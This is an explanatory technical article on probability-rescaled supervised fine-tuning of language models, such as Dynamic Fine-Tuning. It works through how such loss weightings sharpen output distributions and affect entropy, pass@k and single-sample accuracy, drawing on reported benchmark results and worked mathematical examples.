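# Entropy, output diversity and pass@k after probability-rescaled supervised fine-tuning

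## What probability-rescaled fine-tuning is, and how diversity is measured

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a standard way to adapt a model already trained on general text to a particular task, such as solving mathematics problems. SFT uses a fixed set of questions with demonstration answers, written by people or a stronger model, and adjusts the model to raise the probability of each token in those answers. The model before SFT is called the base model.

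Probability-rescaled SFT is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with the loss on each demonstrated token multiplied by a weight that grows with the probability the model already gives that token. Training therefore acts mostly on tokens that were already likely. The best-known version, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), greatly raised the share of mathematics problems that some open models solve in a single attempt. The weighting also sharpens a model, moving probability towards a few outputs, and a sharpened model can do better than before with one attempt per problem but worse with sixteen. The measurements used to test whether this happens in practice, and whether it makes the model less suitable for further training, are easy to misread.

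### The loss and its weight

Write pₜ for the probability that the model gives to the demonstrated token at position t, with the question and all earlier demonstration tokens as context. SFT minimises the sum of the negative logarithms:

SFT loss = −Σₜ log pₜ

Each token has the same weight in this sum, but the loss is most sensitive to changes in the probabilities of the tokens the model rated least likely. A small rise in pₜ lowers the loss by about 1/pₜ times that rise, which is 100 times the rise at a probability of 0.01 but only about 1.1 times at 0.9.

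Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own sampled answers instead of demonstrations. A program checks whether each final answer is correct, and training makes the correct samples more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples a group of answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. DAPO is a later variant of GRPO. Among other changes, it lets unlikely tokens gain more probability and drops questions whose samples are all correct or all incorrect.

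Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, proposed DFT as a one-line change that brings SFT closer to RL; Wu and colleagues presented the paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Their loss is

DFT loss = −Σₜ sg(pₜ) · log pₜ

The symbol sg stands for "stop-gradient", which means that training treats the weight pₜ as a constant when computing the gradient. Without it, training would minimise −p log p, which rises from zero until p = 1/e (about 0.37) and then falls. Any demonstrated token with a probability below 0.37 would therefore be pushed towards zero. With the stop-gradient, the gradient of the loss is minus the gradient of pₜ, so each update pushes towards making the demonstrated token more likely. DFT therefore maximises the probability itself, whereas SFT maximises its logarithm, and the factor 1/pₜ in SFT's gradient disappears.

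Wu and colleagues reached this rule by rewriting SFT as a kind of RL. In this RL problem, the model samples answers to a question and gets a reward of 1 only when a sample matches the demonstration exactly. The SFT gradient equals the gradient of this problem weighted by one divided by the model's probability of the demonstration, so less likely demonstrations produce larger updates. Multiplying by that probability cancels the weight and leaves a reward of 1 for every demonstration, which resembles RL with a correctness check.

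The algebra is sound, but it applies to whole answers, and an answer of several hundred tokens has a vanishingly small probability. When Wu and colleagues weighted each answer by that probability, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open mathematics model from Alibaba, averaged 15.75% on five benchmarks, no better than the untrained checkpoint's 15.92%. Weighting by the geometric mean of the token probabilities gave 17.21%, and weighting each token by its own probability gave 31.58%. The rule that works is similar to the one they derived but not the same, so its success needs some explanation besides the cancelled weight. Wu and colleagues themselves offer the RL reading only as a "theoretical lens".

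DFT uses an online weight, which is computed from the model being trained and changes as the model changes. The alternative is a frozen-reference weight, which is computed once from the model before fine-tuning. Several other online rules appeared within months of DFT, and they differ in how strongly they down-weight unlikely tokens.

Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting (TALR), proposed by Lin and colleagues, weights each token's loss by the token's probability raised to the power 1/τ, subject to a minimum weight, or floor. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the floor as 0.01 and τ as the median, within each training batch, of the average loss per answer. The formula in a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), also divides by the sum of the weights, so implementations may differ.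 When the median is below 1, TALR reduces the weight of unlikely tokens more than DFT does, down to the floor.

In *ProFit*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) replaced the sliding scale with a cut-off. A token counts fully if its current probability exceeds a fixed threshold and otherwise not at all. They based this on an analysis in which Gemini-3-Pro sorted the tokens of reference answers into those that carry the reasoning and those that are interchangeable phrasing. Under Qwen3-4B-Base, the reasoning tokens mostly had high probabilities, while most low-probability tokens were phrasing. If that holds generally, a probability weight mostly discards phrasing. It also discards any reasoning step that the model would not have taken by itself, because the cut-off cannot distinguish such steps from phrasing.

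A token in the demonstration can have a low probability because it is one of ten equally good words, or because the model assigns nearly all the probability to a different continuation. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (Yu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "essentially" and "basically", which are interchangeable, so a low probability for one of them does not indicate an error. Distinguishing these cases requires the entropy H of the next-token distribution, which measures how widely the probability is spread. In-Distribution Fine-Tuning (IDFT), from *Towards On-Policy SFT* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), uses entropy to set the exponent on the probability. Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT), from the paper of the same name (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), uses entropy alone. Its weight is the same whichever token the demonstration contains, so EAFT is related to these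 methods but does not weight by probability.

The table applies each rule to a demonstrated token of probability 0.1 in two situations. In the "conflict" column, one other token has the remaining 0.9. In the "open choice" column, ten tokens, including the demonstrated one, have 0.1 each. The TALR figures assume τ = 0.5, and the ProFit figures assume a threshold of at least 0.1. The IDFT figures leave out the clipping that Zhang and colleagues suggest for practical use.

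| Method | Weight on a token with probability p | Conflict | Open choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DFT | p | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| TALR | p^(1/τ), but at least 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| ProFit | 1 if p exceeds a threshold, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IDFT | p^γ, with γ = exp(−(log p + H)) | about 0.00000006 | 0.1 |
| EAFT | H over the 20 likeliest tokens, divided by ln 20 | 0.11 | 0.77 |

DFT, TALR and ProFit cannot distinguish a token where the choice is open from one that conflicts with a confident prediction. IDFT gives the token the same weight as DFT when the choice is open, but almost no weight when there is a conflict. EAFT also gives conflicting tokens little weight, but it gives a large weight to tokens where the choice is open, which is where a model can keep or lose diversity.

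### What DFT did for accuracy

DFT became known for its results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 100,000 worked solutions from the NuminaMath-CoT collection and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems: Math500, Minerva Math, Olympiad Bench, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. The base model averaged 21.25%, compared with 23.62% after SFT and 37.15% after DFT. On the AIME problems, SFT lowered the score from 6.68% to 2.48%, while DFT raised it to 8.56%. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 31.58% with DFT, which samples no answers during training, and 32.00% with GRPO, which does.

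These figures are means over 16 answers per problem at temperature 1.0. Temperature flattens or sharpens the distribution before each draw, and a value of 1.0 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The figures therefore estimate only how often a single sampled answer is right. If a model answers a problem correctly 60% of the time and spreads the other 40% over various wrong answers, moving probability onto its most common answer raises its score on that problem towards 100%, even though the model cannot solve anything it could not solve before. Some of DFT's gain may be of this kind, but an average over single samples cannot show how much.

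The gain also does not appear on every task. On Natural Questions, a set of real users' factual queries that can be answered from Wikipedia, Wu and colleagues found that the model scored 31.24% before training, 36.62% after SFT and 30.14% after DFT. They argue that weighting tokens by the model's own confidence reinforces outputs to which it already assigns high probability, which helps little when it must learn new facts. This is consistent with the formula, since DFT gives almost no weight to low-probability tokens, such as those that state a fact the model has not learned.

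Other groups have found similar results in mathematics. Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 general instruction examples and tested on mathematics, science questions and instruction-following. DFT beat SFT on Qwen3-4B-Base, averaging 50.30% against 41.39%, but lost to it on Llama-3.1-8B, with 22.38% against 26.70%, and narrowly on OLMo-2-7B. The Llama result conflicts with what Wu and colleagues reported for the same model. On the 500-problem mathematics set that both groups used, Wu and colleagues measured 27.44% for DFT and 16.85% for SFT, while Liu and colleagues measured 17.65% for DFT and 24.75% for SFT. The training data differ so much in size and subject that neither result refutes the other, but together they rule out a fixed advantage for DFT.

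Diao and colleagues fine-tuned instruction-tuned models on correct solutions from a much larger Qwen model. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct averaged 66.5% on three mathematics test sets after SFT and 55.3% after DFT. The demonstrations plausibly contained methods that the smaller model seldom used, and DFT's weighting slows the learning of such methods. DFT seems to work best when the base model already knows the subject and the demonstrations mainly have to bring that knowledge out.

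### Entropy, and the text on which one measures it

Token entropy is the Shannon entropy of the next-token distribution at one position:

H = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, about 0.06 when two tokens split it 99 to 1, 0.69 when they split it evenly, and 2.30 when ten tokens are equally likely. The average entropy over many positions is a quick measure of how concentrated a model's predictions have become.

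The measured entropy depends on the text used. An experimenter can feed the model an existing answer and record the entropy at each position, a procedure called teacher forcing. *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) did this with 64 held-out responses. The experimenter can also let the model write its own answers and record the entropy as it goes. An existing answer takes the model through sentences it might never have started, while its own samples mostly follow high-probability paths.

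Diao and colleagues plotted token probability against entropy for the model's own samples and for the demonstrations. In the model's samples, nearly every token had either high probability or high entropy. In the demonstrations, a distinct cluster of tokens had low probability and low entropy, meaning the model was almost certain that a different token would come next. Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison across several models. They found that most of the text looked alike and traced the difference to a small number of outlying tokens, which an average over a whole answer can easily hide.

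Unlike teacher-forced entropy, own-sample entropy gives the entropy of the model's distribution over complete answers when it is summed along each answer and averaged over many samples. A model with a mean token entropy of only 0.1 over 500 tokens therefore has an answer entropy of 50, which corresponds to about e^50, or 5 × 10^21, equally likely texts. Wording can thus vary enormously even when token entropy is near zero. But token entropy does not show whether those texts contain different ideas, or even different final answers, so a claim about lost problem-solving diversity needs a measure based on the answers themselves.

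### Avg@k and pass@k

Two such measures are common in this literature, both based on k sampled answers per problem. Avg@k is the mean accuracy of the k answers, averaged over problems. It estimates single-sample accuracy, and a larger k only makes the estimate less noisy. The 37.15% above is an Avg@16.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, again averaged over problems. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, took the measure from earlier work on program synthesis and made it standard with Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. Codex solved 28.8% of their 164 programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. They describe pass@k as the score of the best of k samples, chosen by an oracle that knows the tests. The figure is therefore optimistic for someone who needs one good answer and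 has no oracle. It is close to what matters for RL with a correctness check, because when every sample for a problem fails, there is no correct answer to reinforce.

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw k samples and see whether any succeeds. This is correct on average but noisy. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n of samples, count the c correct ones, and compute for each problem

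pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible k-sized selections that contain no correct answer, so the formula yields the share that contains at least one. If one answer in 16 is correct and k is 8, exactly half of the selections include it and the estimate is 0.5. A tempting shortcut puts the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, which gives 0.40 in the same case. Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut is biased, and since the curve bends downwards, it errs on the low side.

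According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), the estimator requires the n samples to be independent draws for the same prompt, and n should be reasonably large relative to k. Chen and colleagues used n = 200 for values of k up to 100. Papers on fine-tuning often use fewer samples. Wang and colleagues compute pass@16 from only 16, which reduces the estimator to its noisy form. Benchmarks can also be small. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a single problem can change the score by 3.3 points. Small differences in pass@16 on a single competition are therefore not very reliable.

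Pass@k also depends on sampling temperature. For one mid-sized Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because repeated attempts help more when they differ. Comparing two models at a single temperature can therefore favour one of them. A model sharpened by fine-tuning might recover part of its pass@k at a higher temperature, and finding out requires testing it at several temperatures.

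A hypothetical benchmark of ten problems shows how much the two measures can differ. Model A solves each problem with probability 0.3, while model B solves four with probability 0.95 each and never solves the other six. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a simple model of repeated sampling in which pass@k for a single problem with success probability p is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The benchmark score is the mean over problems.

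| | Avg (single sample) | Pass@2 | Pass@4 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 51% | 76% | 99.7% |
| Model B | 38% | 39.9% | 40.0% | 40.0% |

B scores higher than A with one sample but lower with two. If every problem had B's average success rate of 38%, the formula would give a pass@16 above 99.9%, but B's true pass@16 is at its ceiling of 40%. The gap arises because pass@k depends on how success rates are spread across problems, which the average does not show. Fine-tuning that turned A into B would therefore appear as an improvement in any table of single-sample accuracy.

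Even so, pass@k captures diversity only narrowly, because it measures whether any sampled answer is correct and ignores how the model reached it. Suppose one model always attacks a geometry problem with coordinates and succeeds 30% of the time, while another succeeds equally often but varies between coordinates, trigonometry and a classical construction. Both have the same pass@k on that problem, but the second model is more versatile, which could help on a problem where coordinates fail. Detecting this difference requires comparing the solutions themselves.

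Pass@k also counts lucky guesses. Automatic checks on mathematics benchmarks usually look only at the final answer, which is often a short number. On a multiple-choice question with four options, blind guessing passes at least once in 16 tries about 99% of the time. If bad reasoning ends on the right small integer in one sample out of ten, pass@16 for that problem is 81%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing is less likely to succeed, though a model's wrong answers are not spread evenly over that range. Lucky guesses raise the score more as k grows. A fall in pass@16 after fine-tuning can therefore mean either that the model has lost valid ways to solve problems or that it makes fewer scattered guesses, and the score alone cannot distinguish the two.

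## Why the weighting concentrates probability: the mathematics

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Training changes the probabilities by changing the logits, so we can compare SFT and DFT by how far one demonstration moves the logits. Worked examples without a named source are derived from the published formulas and are not results from the papers.

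### The push on one token

Let the demonstrated token have probability p. For a step of unit size, SFT raises its logit by 1 − p and lowers each other token's logit by that token's probability. DFT multiplies the whole update by p, so it raises the demonstrated token's logit by p(1 − p), which is the derivative of p with respect to that logit.

| Probability p | SFT push, 1 − p | DFT push, p(1 − p) |
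|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

DFT's push on a target token's logit is strongest when the token's probability p is 0.5 and is as weak at 0.01 as at 0.99, whereas SFT's push keeps growing as p falls. At p = 0.9, the two are nearly equal. DFT therefore still reinforces likely tokens as SFT does, but it removes most of SFT's effect of raising the probability of unlikely ones.

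DFT's update on a demonstration token never pushes that token's probability down. Li, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that a non-negative weight can change the size of this update but cannot reverse it. An unlikely token becomes less likely under DFT only because updates from other demonstrations push up the probability of competing tokens more strongly.

### One context with two continuations

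Suppose the same context occurs many times in the training data, and the demonstrations continue with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time. Write p for the model's probability of A. SFT maximises

0.6 log p + 0.4 log(1 − p)

which peaks at p = 0.6, so the model reproduces the split in the data. DFT follows the gradient of

0.6 p + 0.4 (1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2 p

If 60% of demonstrations are A and 40% are B, the chance that a model's sample matches a randomly chosen demonstration is linear in p, the probability the model assigns to A, and is highest at p = 1. A model that samples A and B at 60/40 matches 52% of the time, while a model that always produces A matches 60% of the time. Maximizing the DFT objective therefore eliminates B to gain eight percentage points.

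The base model's initial probabilities affect how fast this happens but not the final result. DFT's average push on A's logit is 0.2 p(1 − p), which is positive for every p strictly between 0 and 1. Given enough training, even a base model that gave B a probability of 70% and A 30% would converge to always producing A. With two tokens, then, DFT sharpens the model towards the more common continuation in the data, even if the base model gave the other a higher probability.

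Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, place both methods in one family of losses:

(1 − p^α) / α

As α approaches zero, this loss becomes SFT's −log p. At α = 1 it is 1 − p, which has the same gradient as DFT. The gradient on the demonstrated token's logit has magnitude p^α (1 − p), so a larger α shifts the emphasis towards more probable tokens. For α between 0 and 1, the loss is minimized when each token's probability is proportional to q^(1/(1−α)), where q is the token's share of the demonstrations. This is equivalent to sampling from the data distribution at temperature 1 − α. The temperature is 1 for SFT, which reproduces the data distribution, and 0 for DFT, which always picks the most common token.

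When α is above 1, the result of training depends on the model's starting probabilities. With α = 2, the average loss in the 60/40 example is highest at p = 0.4, and training moves away from that point in both directions. A base model that starts with 30% on A and 70% on B would converge on B, even though most demonstrations show A. TALR has this exponent when τ = 0.5, but its floor on the weight would keep about 1.5% of the probability on A.

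A frozen-reference weight behaves differently because it stays fixed during training. The objective is still a sum of logarithms, but each token is weighted in proportion to q times its base probability. The optimum is that product, rescaled to sum to one. From a 30/70 base, the products are 0.18 and 0.28, which rescale to about 0.39 and 0.61.

| Rule | Share of A at the end, from a 30/70 base |
|---|---|
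| SFT | 60% |
| Family with α = 0.5 | 69% |
| Family with α = 0.9 | 98% |
| DFT (α = 1) | 100% |
| Family with α = 2 | 0% |
| Frozen-reference weight | 39% |
| ProFit, threshold below 0.3 | 60% |
| EAFT | 60% |

ProFit keeps the 60/40 split because it gives equal weight to all tokens above its threshold. If B fell below the threshold, its demonstrations would be ignored and the model would learn to produce only A. EAFT also keeps the split because it gives A and B the same weight at a given position. The collapse comes from a weight that rises with the probability of the demonstrated token, and keeps rising as training increases that probability. Reducing the weight on some tokens, as ProFit and EAFT do, is therefore not enough by itself to collapse a mixture.

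### The exact link to reinforcement learning

The same comparison works for any number of tokens. Write qᵢ for the share of demonstrations that continue with token i, and pᵢ for the model's probability of it. Under DFT, a demonstration of token i raises logit i by pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and a demonstration of another token j lowers it by pⱼpᵢ. Averaging over the demonstrations gives

SFT moves logit i by qᵢ − pᵢ

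DFT moves logit i by pᵢ (qᵢ − q̄), where q̄ = Σⱼ pⱼ qⱼ

Here q̄ is the average data frequency of tokens sampled from the model. If a model chooses one token and receives reward rᵢ for token i, the policy gradient, the basic update in RL, moves logit i by pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), where r̄ is the model's average reward. The DFT update is identical when each token's reward is its frequency in the data, rᵢ = qᵢ. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' RL interpretation, since token i matches a randomly drawn demonstration with probability qᵢ.

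The formula also shows how the base model can matter when training is short. Suppose the data split 40/35/25 over three tokens and the base model splits 1/59/40. SFT moves the three logits by +0.39, −0.24 and −0.15, which immediately promotes the most common token in the data. DFT moves them by about +0.0009, +0.023 and −0.024. The second token gains most at first because both the data and the base model support it. The first token would eventually become the most probable, but a training run of ordinary length could end long before then.

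The equivalence with RL holds at a single position in a fixed text. DFT takes its contexts from the demonstrations, whereas RL takes them from the model's own answers. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* points out that rewriting the choice of token as a sample from the model does not change where the preceding text comes from. DFT therefore gives no signal about what to do after mistakes that don't appear in the demonstrations. It also scores each token immediately by its match with the data, while RL with a correctness check scores it by whether the finished answer is correct.

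If a token C begins an equally valid solution but never appears in the data, DFT gives it zero reward and lowers its logit by p_C q̄. A program that checks answers would instead reward C as much as A or B.

This difference affects diversity even among the demonstrated options. Suppose A and B both always lead to correct answers. A correctness check gives both a reward of 1, so neither is better than average and the policy gradient leaves the model's split unchanged. DFT assigns them rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, so it keeps moving towards A. In this idealised case, DFT removes a correct option that RL would have kept. Real RL uses limited samples, so it can drift towards one option by chance.

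### When each context has only one demonstration

In practice, training data rarely repeat a context. A few sentences into a worked solution, the preceding text is usually unique, so the data contain a single continuation with a frequency of 1. SFT and DFT then have the same optimum, which gives the demonstrated token all the probability. Shen (2026) argues in *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome* that with one reference solution, the best prediction under SFT has zero entropy in each context, but adds that this argument does not determine the entropy of a finite model trained in practice.

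The 60/40 example therefore cannot explain a difference between the methods if the model treats every context separately and trains until it fits perfectly. Any difference must come from stopping training earlier or sharing parameters between contexts.

We can calculate the effect of stopping early for a position with two possible tokens and one demonstration. Training time here is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, with small steps. To raise the demonstrated token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5, SFT takes 2.8 units and DFT takes 54, about 19 times as long. From 0.5 to 0.9, SFT takes 5.1 units and DFT takes 6.6, or 1.3 times as long. A DFT run can therefore nearly finish raising the tokens that started above one half while those that started near zero have hardly moved. Wu and colleagues observed that DFT raises some token probabilities and lowers others, while SFT raises them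 more uniformly.

Because a model shares parameters across contexts, the 60/40 example can also apply when no context repeats. In a set of 1,000 different geometry problems, 600 might have solutions that begin with coordinates and 400 might have solutions that begin with a classical construction. If the model cannot tell from the problem which opening will follow, it has to make much the same prediction for all of them. SFT then favours a 60/40 split, while DFT favours coordinates every time. With many passes over the data, the model could memorise which opening goes with which problem, and SFT would also approach certainty on the training set. Li, Qiu and colleagues trained for a single pass, which leaves less room for memorising. How much a real model pools its contexts in this way would have to be measured.

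### When entropy falls

Suppose we take a distribution with entropy H and shift a small amount of probability to token k, drawing it from the other tokens in proportion to what they have. The new distribution is a mixture of the old one with certainty about k. Per unit of weight on k in that mixture, entropy initially changes by

−(log pₖ + H)

so it falls when pₖ > exp(−H) and rises when pₖ is smaller. In a 90/10 split the threshold is 0.72. Raising the likelier token lowers entropy, and raising the other one increases it.

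*On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wang, Xie et al., 2026) derives the same threshold, exp(−H), for a change to a single logit. A real gradient step also lowers the other logits, especially that of the strongest competitor, so it does not follow this threshold exactly. For such a step, the paper defines the score Sₖ = pₖ(H + log pₖ) and shows that raising token k lowers entropy only if Sₖ exceeds the average score under the model's own distribution. This average is never negative, so pₖ > exp(−H) is necessary for entropy to fall but not sufficient.

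For example, suppose one token has probability 0.5, a second has 0.2, and thirty others have 0.01 each. The threshold exp(−H) is about 0.13. The second token is above it, so shifting probability to that token along the mixture path lowers entropy. But a gradient step on the same token raises entropy, because much of the probability it gains comes from the leading token. The corrected condition still treats the logits at one position as free to move independently, which shared parameters do not allow.

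We can calculate each method's effect on entropy directly for a 90/10 split. The table gives the initial change per unit of step size.

| Token in the demonstration | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|
| The one with probability 0.9 | −0.040 | −0.036 |
| The one with probability 0.1 | +0.356 | +0.036 |

Suppose the demonstrations follow the model's own 90/10 split between two tokens. Under SFT, nine small falls in entropy offset one large rise, so the average change is zero. DFT keeps the falls almost intact but cuts the rise to a tenth, so entropy drops. With more than two tokens, DFT's average update on data that match the model makes two independent samples more likely to agree, unless all tokens with nonzero probability are equally likely.

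Wang and colleagues' analysis of RL shows a related balance, in which the differences between Sₖ and its average cancel out when a model trains on its own samples. Entropy changes only if rewards are correlated with Sₖ, and it falls when tokens with high Sₖ, which are mostly high-probability tokens, tend to receive higher rewards. Because DFT uses data frequency as the reward, it creates this correlation whenever the base model favours continuations that are common in the data.

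Wang and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-Instruct models with GRPO on mathematics problems. In rewarded answers, entropy fell when they kept only the updates to tokens with positive scores and rose when they kept only those to tokens with negative scores. Both effects reversed in penalised answers. Ignoring tokens with extreme scores in penalised answers slowed the loss of entropy. On AIME 2024, the better of their two versions raised the 7B model's average accuracy from 16.88% to 19.69% and its pass@32 from 50.00% to 56.67%, although the pass@32 gain is only two problems.

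Under the same theory, raising the probability of unlikely tokens in rewarded answers tends to increase entropy, which is why DAPO lets their probability rise more than GRPO does. DFT's weight instead shrinks the updates to unlikely tokens.

### Strong and weak base models

*Beyond Log Likelihood* measures how well a base model already knows a task by the average probability the model gives the training tokens. It compares SFT with the loss −p, which is equivalent to DFT, on mathematics, medical questions, and figfont puzzles, in which keyboard characters form large letters. Each row below shows one of the models tested.

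| Task and model | Average probability before training | SFT | −p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.67% | 36.51% |
| Medicine, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 47.23% | 45.89% |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 35.20% | 0.00% |

As α increased, accuracy in mathematics rose until about α = 1 and then stayed level up to 10. Accuracy on the puzzles was highest at 0.1, the smallest value tested, and fell quickly as α approached 1. SFT also scored higher in seven languages with little training data, averaging 16.1% against 11.5% on Llama-3.1-8B.

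Li and colleagues sampled the mathematics answers at temperature 1.0 but used temperature 0 for medicine and the puzzles, which complicates this comparison. Sharpening alone can raise a score at temperature 1.0 but not at temperature 0, so part of the advantage in mathematics may come from the sampling temperature. The temperature difference cannot explain the total failure on the puzzles, and the same pattern appears when the task stays fixed and the model grows. After general instruction training, a judge preferred answers from the −p version of Qwen2.5 to those from the SFT version 41.0% of the time at 3 billion parameters, 49.6% at 7 billion and 57.5% at 14 billion, after adjusting for length.

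The puzzle results also support the argument about finite training. The loss −p directly maximises the average probability of the training tokens, so it should beat SFT on that measure if both train for long enough. Li and colleagues found that −p reached a higher average probability than SFT in mathematics but a lower one on the puzzles, as one would expect if its updates were too small to move tokens with a probability near 0.01.

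Li and colleagues also prove a theorem, in a simplified setting, about only the initial rate of progress in training. They measure progress by the chance that a token sampled from the model matches one drawn from the true distribution. At the start of training, −p increases this chance faster than SFT if the base model is strong, while SFT increases it faster if the model is weak. A strong model is roughly one that, in at least 70% of cases, gives a combined probability of 0.55 or more to the training token and a separately drawn true token. They model a weak one as guessing uniformly over the vocabulary.

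Like DFT's own objective, this measure of progress is linear in the model's probabilities, and in the 60/40 example it is highest for a model that always produces A. The theorem is therefore about single-sample accuracy, not diversity. DFT's push is never larger than SFT's, so SFT makes more progress when the training token and the true token agree. DFT can make more progress overall only through cases where the two differ. In those cases the training token might be an error or a valid alternative such as B, and the calculation treats both as noise. The accuracy gain in the theorem therefore comes partly from the same effect that removes alternatives.

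Li and colleagues tested the effect of label noise by training Qwen2.5-14B on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. With the original labels, SFT scored 95.0% and −p scored 93.4%. After they corrupted a small part of the labels, SFT fell to 27.0% while −p still scored 91.6%. Label noise is therefore a good reason to use a probability weight, even for someone who does not want a less diverse model.

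Mathematics scores seem to improve even without a loss that collapses mixtures. Ordinary SFT restricted to tokens with a probability of at least 0.2 averaged 38.16% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, slightly more than training with −p. In the 60/40 example, such a cut-off preserves the split as long as both tokens stay above it. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the largest gains came from training only on the 10% of tokens that the base model rated most likely. These tokens contain little that is new to the model, so much of the improvement there probably came from making its existing abilities more reliable.

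### Closeness to the expert's distribution

A demonstration is one draw from the distribution of answers its author might have written. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) ask in *InfoSFT* which weighting brings a model closest to that distribution for a limited change to the model. They measure both the closeness and the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they differ.

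In their analysis, each demonstrated token earns a reward, and the model moves to the distribution with the highest expected reward minus a penalty for its KL divergence from the base model. The solution adds an amount u to the token's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). DFT uses the same u for every demonstrated token, while SFT's u is proportional to 1/p. If the expert would choose the token with probability q, the divergence from the expert changes by

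log(1 − p + p e^u) − q u

The best u is the expert's log-odds minus the model's. It is zero when the model's probability for the token equals the expert's, and negative when the model's is higher. DFT's u is positive in both cases. In the 60/40 example, each demonstration of A adds u to the log-odds of A and each demonstration of B subtracts u, so the log-odds of A rise by 0.2u per demonstration on average, whatever the model's current split. SFT takes larger steps when the demonstrated token is less likely under the model, so its average change is zero when the model's split is 60/40.

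Sabbaghi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their rule, which replaces the expert's unknown log-odds with a constant, reduces the divergence more than SFT or DFT does, but they do not rank SFT against DFT. One condition is that the model gives each demonstrated token at most about 0.135 times the average probability that the expert gives such tokens. In the mathematics data that Li, Qiu and colleagues used, between 73% and 81% of tokens started with a probability above 0.55, so the proof does not cover most of them.

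For small steps, the same framework does allow a comparison of SFT with DFT. Suppose the demonstrated token has probability 0.01 at one position and 0.9 at another, and the expert would choose each with probability 0.95. For the same small KL divergence from the base model, SFT reduces the divergence from the expert about three times as much as DFT. If the unlikely token was instead a quirk of wording that the expert would choose only 2% of the time, DFT reduces the divergence about 1.8 times as much as SFT. Which method is better depends on whether the expert would be likely to choose the unlikely tokens in the demonstrations again.

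Sabbaghi and colleagues propose a rule that is close to DFT with an added reward for uncertainty. They show that, apart from a cut-off that ignores very likely tokens, its objective is a constant times DFT's objective, plus the entropy of the choice between the demonstrated token and everything else. With their constant, the optimum in the 60/40 example is about 63/37, so at least in this simple case, a fairly small change to DFT's weight keeps nearly all of the mixture that DFT would remove.

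## Token probabilities and entropy inside trained models

Whether DFT removes alternatives in a real model depends on how far the model shares its predictions between contexts, which the formulas don't specify. Researchers can test this by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the tokens of a fixed text before and after training. The comparison doesn't require grading answers, so it shows sharpening whether or not the sharpening makes the model more accurate.

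### Probabilities on the training set

Wu and colleagues plotted histograms of token probabilities on the training set before training and after training with several methods. SFT shifted the whole distribution upwards, mainly by raising the probabilities of the least likely tokens, while the share of tokens in the highest bin barely grew. DFT enlarged both the highest and the lowest bins, producing two peaks.

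The earlier example, in which 60% of demonstrations continue with A and 40% with B, predicts these shapes. After SFT, 60% of the demonstrated tokens would have a probability of 0.6 and the rest 0.4. After enough DFT, 60% would have a probability near 1 and the rest near 0.

DFT never lowers the probability of the token it is training on, so the growth of the lowest bin means that updates from other demonstrations lowered the probability of some tokens. This is evidence that the model shares information between contexts, as the argument about mixtures requires. It is harder to judge how many tokens moved, because the histogram's vertical axis is logarithmic and a bin with 1% of the tokens can look almost as tall as one with 10%.

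The two peaks do not determine the entropy either. Entropy is always low where the demonstrated token has probability 0.99, but where that token has probability 0.001, entropy can be 0.008 (if one other token has all the remaining probability) or 6.9 (if a thousand tokens are equally likely).

Wu and colleagues found that the lowest bin contains mostly connectives and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and the comma. They suggest that a model may do better if training puts less effort into tokens with a grammatical function, much as teachers have students concentrate on concepts rather than connecting words. The lowest bin would then be a sign of healthy regularisation. But "the" and the comma are among the most common tokens in English text, so they would probably dominate a random sample of tokens too. The finding would be stronger evidence for this explanation if these words were more frequent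 in the lowest bin than in the data as a whole.

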